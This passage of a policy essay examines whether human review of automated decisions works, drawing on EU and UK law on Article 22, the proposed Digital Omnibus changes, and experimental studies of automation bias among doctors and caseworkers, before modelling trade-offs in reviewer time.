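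Other companies have shown that their employees did exercise judgement. In January 2021 the Spanish authority found that Caixabank's customer profiles fell outside Article 22 because staff used them to make their own decisions about credit and prices. It still fined the bank €6 million for not properly telling customers about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent. In 2022 the same authority accepted that employees at the dating app Grindr analysed automated warnings before blocking accounts. Mike doubts that this reasoning would apply to platforms that moderate millions of items a day, where employees can hardly judge each one independently.

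Together, the decisions suggest that a reviewer must be able to understand the machine's output and have both the authority and a practical opportunity to depart from it. Claudio Sarra, whom Mike cites, would require the organisation to prove that a human intervened materially in the individual case; general monitoring of the system would not be enough. Sarra also seems to require that the intervention would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, that goes too far, because a reviewer who studies a file for an hour and agrees with the machine has still reviewed it. A better test is whether the reviewer *could* have changed the result.

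The EU Court has set a stricter standard for checks on air passengers. An EU directive lets governments compare travellers' booking data with police databases and with profiles of suspects. In 2018 and 2019, five out of six people the automated checks flagged were false matches. In June 2022 the Court ruled that an official must review each match individually before authorities act against the traveller. Reviewers must have clear rules to follow, and their conclusion takes precedence over the automated result. The Court also barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged someone.

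In these checks, software can clear a passenger on its own, but an official must be involved in any decision against one. A machine-first default, with human review only on request, would work badly here because travellers do not know that a database has flagged them and so cannot ask for a review. Since five in six matches are false, an official who confirmed them all would be wrong most of the time, which makes token review easier to detect than at a bank whose software is usually right.

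All of these tests concern what the organisation has arranged for its reviewers. The next section covers experiments on whether people with the time and authority to disagree with a machine actually do so.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposal. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

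The change from a ban to a permission attracted much of the criticism, but it probably matters less than the change to the contract exception. "You may not do this unless" and "you may do this only if" are logically equivalent. The new wording could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

The new contract exception would have clearer effects. Under a strict reading of the present text, a company can rely on the exception only if it could not fulfil the contract without automating the decision. Companies nearly always could, because employees can assess loan applications, as they did for decades. The Commission argued that the possibility of a human decision should not stop a company from automating, and that stating this would give companies legal certainty. If several automated methods worked equally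 well, the company would have to use the least intrusive one.

There is a reasonable case for this, since a shopper who applies at 11 p.m. to pay for a washing machine in instalments would probably prefer an answer in seconds to one the next morning. The Austrian authority also accepted the contract exception for the energy supplier, even though an employee could surely have checked the application. Companies in countries with stricter regulators may therefore face a rule that companies elsewhere do not.

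*Beyond Simplification*, a paper by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the new test would be circular. A company could design its service around automation and then cite that design as proof that it needed automation. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and people to have to argue afterwards that a machine should not have decided about them. It also fears that human intervention would become a formality.

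The Commission's proposal would leave paragraph 3 unchanged, so people would ketheir right to ask for a human, but more of them would have to use it. For example, an employer with 5,000 applications might argue that it needs software to reject most of them before it can conclude a contract. A strict reading of the current text requires a human to be involved in those rejections, whereas under the proposal a rejected applicant might have to request one. Applicants who have received only a polite refusal have little reason to think a request is worthwhile.

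The EU's data protection regulators took a middle position. Their joint opinion of February 2026, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises, recommended keeping the prohibition in principle and clarifying when automation is necessary for a contract. The clarification would address the Commission's complaint about uncertainty, but how much it would change depends on its content.

Later that month, the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a first compromise text. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the text deleted both the change to Article 22 and the passage explaining it, so the article would stay as it is. EDRi welcomed this and urged governments not to reopen the question. Business groups were less happy with the Council's general direction. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's comment *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*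 called the retreat from simpler GDPR rules a step in entirely the wrong direction.

The member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, and that the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to decide in February 2027. The original Article 22 therefore still applies as of December 2026. If the February deletion carried over into the Council's final position, the Commission would need Parliament's support to revive its version, and would probably have to do a lot of persuading in the Council too.

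### Britain's machine default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the European Union but has since changed this part of it. Bristows describes an earlier bill, never passed, that would have limited the general ban to decisions involving sensitive data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopted the same basic idea. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions without a contract, a specific law or explicit consent, as long as it provides safeguards. It must inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

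| | EU: Article 22 today | EU: Commission's proposal | UK: 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision for a contract | Machine allowed if automation is necessary | Machine allowed even if a human could decide | Machine allowed |
| Decision without a contract, authorising law or consent | Human must be involved | Human must be involved | Machine usually allowed |
| Decision using sensitive data | Consent or a substantial public interest needed | The same | Similar limits |
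| What the person can request | Human intervention and a chance to contest | The same | The same |
| What counts as solely automated | Courts and regulators decide | The same | No meaningful human involvement; ministers can specify further |

The Austrian case would probably have ended differently under the British rules, because KSV1870, which had no exception to rely on, would not have needed one. The consumer could have asked for a human, but would have had to learn about the score and make the request before the energy offer expired.

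An advantage of the British approach is that organisations have less reason to employ a token human when they are allowed to automate a decision. They could still use one to avoid explanations and requests for review, but they no longer need one to get around a ban. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without *meaningful* human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could set a low standard.

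Fines and court rulings don't show how many people ask for a human, which largely determines whether Britain's rule leaves more mistakes uncorrected. OQ's case shows only that one person persisted for years. Comparing the two systems would require knowing how many people organisations refuse automatically, how many of those people request human intervention, how long they wait, and how often the human changes the result. A lender that received 50 requests in a year might have refused almost nobody wrongly, or it might have hidden the option well. If its staff reversed 25 of those refusals, we could infer little about the thousands of people who never asked, as with appeals against American insurers. Regulators could learn more by requiring lenders to report these numbers and by checking a random sample of uncontested refusals.

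## Studies of what human reviewers do with a case

Reaching a human reviewer helps a wronged person only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Courts applying Article 22 ask whether a reviewer could depart from the machine's result. Experiments can show whether reviewers depart from it in the right cases, because the researchers know the correct answers.

Most of these experiments are about people who make or review decisions, such as doctors and recruiters. The results apply less to customer service agents who can listen to a complaint but cannot pay a refund, like some at Level 1 in Dukes and Zhu's model.

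### When the machine is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A reviewer who confirms a wrongful refusal makes an error of commission.

Dratsch and colleagues found a very large effect among 27 radiologists, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

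| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the effect in a hospital could be smaller.

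Training in AI does not seem to stop doctors from relying too much on flawed AI advice. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who could consult flawed AI advice with doctors who could consult error-free advice. Patel, in the newsletter AI-Rx, puts accuracy at 84.9% in the error-free group and 14 percentage points lower in the flawed-advice group, although all the doctors were free to ignore the AI.

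An experiment with caseworkers comes closer to people's disputes with public agencies. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 people from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set each chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%.

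The caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. On the questions this group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so many caseworkers gave up an answer they would probably have got right by themselves. But the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, and a real reviewer could open the policy manual.

How often a reviewer agrees with the machine is a poor measure of whether the review works. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases with either AI, so they often rejected the advice, but no more often when it was discriminatory. The Commission's summary, by EU Policy Lab (2025), also reports that the fair AI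 reduced gender bias, which suggests that improving the software achieved more than having a human check it.

In an experiment cited by *BiasLab* (2026), participants followed biased advice much more closely. They chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

Experts doing their usual work seem less susceptible to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's site for small online jobs, who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. Another three of the nine gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also gave experts realistic tasks.

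That is encouraging for hospitals, but some professional reviewers work under conditions more like those of the online workers. For example, an insurer's doctor who has to get through hundreds of files a day and never meets the patients also has a reason to hurry.

### When the machine is right

Reviewers also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. When caseworkers in Gosciak's study had a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate, they answered only 76% of the questions correctly. On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22% alone and 65% when every chatbot suggestion was right, though accepting every suggestion would have given them 100%.

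Caseworkers answered far more accurately with the chatbot's help, but considerably less accurately than the best chatbots did alone. Gosciak and colleagues also tested a real chatbot built for this kind of work, which would have scored between 76% and 82% on the same sets of questions. At that level, the caseworkers' judgement reduced accuracy less, because they had more chatbot mistakes to reject.

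*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it could not count the problems that people miss when a system gives no alert.

Doctors have shown the same reluctance. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. The model did not significantly improve their reasoning. Working alone, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval, 2 to 30 points). Newer models are considerably better, so the gap has probably widened for cases like these,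 where all the relevant facts are in the file.

### Green's argument about false security

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies ask of them, yet the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software. If the software then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

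Green's examples include police use of face recognition in London and Detroit, where officers' checks of the software's matches were weak. Green gave the *Financial Times* a more ordinary reason why oversight fails, which is that the overseers "have many cases to review". The comment, quoted in a 2025 Ford School notice, was about systems like Gmail's spam protection.

Before an agency adopts the software, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public approval. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails. American policy seems to be moving the other way. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard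 in plans for government AI.

The best-known example of token review comes from private insurance. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with about 25,000 hours if each refusal had taken five minutes. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. But patients could still be left with the bill. The software only matched diagnoses with procedures, so even a basic system can produce refusals faster than anyone can read them.

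Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals is less extreme. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state wanted an AI tool to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and draft a recommendation for a human referee to review. The referee would sign the ruling if they agreed with it and otherwise have to revise it, in which case the state agency would investigate the discrepancy.

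Investigating cases where the referee disagrees could be a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it gives a busy referee a reason to approve the tool's recommendation. It would be fairer to also investigate a random sample of approved recommendations. That would find errors that both the tool and the referee had missed, and disagreeing would no longer be the only thing that led to an investigation.

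Green's pessimism does not fit every case. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses and usually caught them, and they made fewer errors overall when they worked with the model. Because the 6.5% is based on their own reports, it may leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Still, the trial is the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce.

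### What helps a reviewer to disagree

*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that reviewers rely less on a machine if they have to reach their own view before they see its answer. A lender could hide the software's score until an employee had read the application and recorded a provisional decision. This is harder for an appeal, because the reviewer knows the machine refused the applicant. The lender could avoid this problem by mixing appeals with applications the machine had approved, but its reviewers would have more files to read.

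Explanations reduce reviewers' over-reliance on a machine's answer when checking it is easy compared with doing the whole task, but otherwise they can increase it. A reviewer can check "Refused because of an unpaid debt from March 2024" in a minute or two. A list of twenty weighted factors looks more thorough but may be almost impossible to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to confirm independently.

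In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when that took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A company that wants real reviews could require the same number of clicks and a written reason whether the reviewer approves or overrules a refusal.

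There is surprisingly little evidence that more time per case helps reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, describes the effect of time limits in earlier research as ambiguous. The physicians in Goh's study had several minutes for each case, with a median of almost nine for those using the language model, and still did not benefit much from the model. Reviewers must need some minimum time, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but beyond that minimum, extra time may be of little use to a reviewer who has nothing new to look at.

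The power to overrule is even harder to study in these experiments, because the participants always have it. Their answer is final, and no manager asks why they overruled the machine so often. Human review could be much worse than the experiments suggest when an employer sets quotas or questions every reversal. The studies of automation bias described here did not vary the penalty for disagreeing with the machine, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias appears to vary with accountability.

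### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Green wants better evidence for human oversight, but Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that people have no general right to a human decision. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, starts with a case that seems to support such a right. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because she had failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, and it took a conscientious person to find the mistake.

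Huq replies that one such case reveals little about the system as a whole. A reviewer who corrects some of the machine's errors may add others, and the total is what matters. Before 2005, federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion, the differences between their sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq also cites research in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode a risk score.

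On some tasks, software alone does better than the people it would replace. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq cites a study which estimated that if software decided which people accused of domestic violence to release, the share who reoffended could fall from 20% to 10%. Huq also describes how Flint, Michigan, came under pressure from residents and in 2018 dropped a tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement and found far fewer bad pipes.

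Huq then considers a narrower right, under which only people refused by the machine could appeal to a human. This would still introduce new errors, because wealth, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of their case. Some people who deserved a refusal would persuade the reviewer, and in a welfare system the money they received could have gone to someone in need. Levesque (2024) calls a related inequality "analog privilege", in which humans review the online content of a select few while everyone else gets automated guesses.

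A human reviewer may also have nothing to add. If the law lists the facts that count and the software has them all, an applicant's other reasons are irrelevant. If the software lacks an important fact, Huq would rather add it for everyone than wait for individuals to complain, since correcting cases one at a time can delay fixing the software.

Huq also does not accept that a human decision is always more dignified. A hurried official may take a dislike to an applicant or make them discuss embarrassing matters with a stranger, while some people find it easier to deal with software that does not judge them. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforced through audits and tests of the whole system. Huq would not use machines for moral judgements or for predictions for which there are no good data.

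This is a strong case, and later research supports part of it. In 2020 Huq saw no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning, but there is now a good deal of evidence, which makes a right to a human reviewer look less valuable. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected dignity, and calls for other ways to support human agency.

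But much of Huq's evidence about overrides comes from predictions of what someone will do, which nobody can check when the decision is made. Many disputes with companies and agencies are about something that has already happened. A reviewer could find out, for example, whether Taylor was the person in the record. Probation officers' poor forecasts of crime are weak evidence that reviewers would be bad at checking such facts.

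Huq also limits the argument to governments. A company that keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a refund has less reason to calibrate its software, and the error may be discovered only if an individual complains. Huq concedes that public agencies, too, can have financial reasons to keep flawed records. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions as well as oversight of the whole system. The two seem to work well together, because successful challenges show auditors where to look.

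Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the idea that human judgement should be replaced just because it is flawed. They argue that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of error rates can miss. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with Huq and would judge decisions by their quality, whether humans or machines make them. That is probably the right standard for someone who is owed $60. It is harder to apply when deciding whether someone deserves leniency, where people disagree about the correct answer.

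### The same hours spread over more cases

Huq's worry about who appeals no longer applies if every refusal automatically goes to a human reviewer, but reviewers then have less time for each one. Suppose an agency's software refuses 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them wrongly, and the agency has 500 hours of reviewers' time. Reviewers could spend 3 minutes on every refusal. If the agency instead reviews refusals only on request, and 200 of the wrongly refused applicants and 800 of the others ask, reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each.

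Assume that a 30-minute review catches 90% of wrong refusals, that a 3-minute review catches 30%, and that both overturn 2% of correct refusals by mistake:

| | Review every refusal | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Time per case | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 300 | 180 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 180 | 16 |
| Mistakes that remain, of both kinds | 880 | 836 |

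Reviewing every refusal helps 120 more wrongly refused people, even though the reviews are much worse. It would help more of them as long as the short reviews caught over 18% of the errors. But it leaves more mistakes in total, because the reviewers wrongly approve 180 applications.

In this example, reviewing every refusal is the better arrangement if a mistaken approval does less than about 73% as much harm as a mistaken refusal. That seems likely for a small refund but is much less clear for bail, where a mistaken release can lead to a violent crime.

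A full human default would leave reviewers even less time per case. If humans also had to decide 40,000 applications that the software would have approved, the same 500 hours would allow 36 seconds for each case. An agency that wanted careful decisions would have to hire many more people or accept a long queue.

The software's accuracy matters as well. If *c* is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch and *r* the share of correct refusals that they overturn, reviewing every refusal reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

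share of refusals that are wrong > r / (c + r)

With the 3-minute reviews, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 6%. In the inspector general's sample of Medicare Advantage refusals, 13% were wrongful, which is above the threshold. But if software made only 100 wrong refusals in 10,000, the short reviews would correct 30 of them and overturn 198 correct ones, raising the total from 100 mistakes to 268. Reviewers who see one error in every hundred files may also stop looking for errors, which would lower *c* and leave more wrong refusals in place.

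People who ask for a review can also bring new information. A reviewer who automatically receives a refusal sees the same file as the software, including any false record in it, while someone who appeals can explain, for example, that a debt on file belongs to another person with the same name. An agency could get some of this benefit without making people ask, by sending them the proposed refusal and its reasons before the review. People who didn't reply would still get a review, though a less informed one.

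No published study seems to have measured this trade-off. Gosciak and colleagues gave every caseworker 45 questions, and Dratsch's radiologists all read 50 mammograms, so neither experiment can show how reviewing changes as the caseload grows. *Learning When to Automate* models how to divide limited human time between cases, but it includes no observations of reviewers doing so.

An agency could run the missing experiment with its own staff. It would take several thousand closed cases, have independent experts establish the right answer to each, and then randomly assign reviewers with the same working hours to long or short queues. Some short queues should contain only cases in which the applicant had appealed, along with whatever the applicant sent in. The agency could then compare how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones each group overturned. It would need to keep the reviewers'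 usual targets and managers in place, because reviewers may behave differently if they know that nobody will question a reversal than if they have to explain it.
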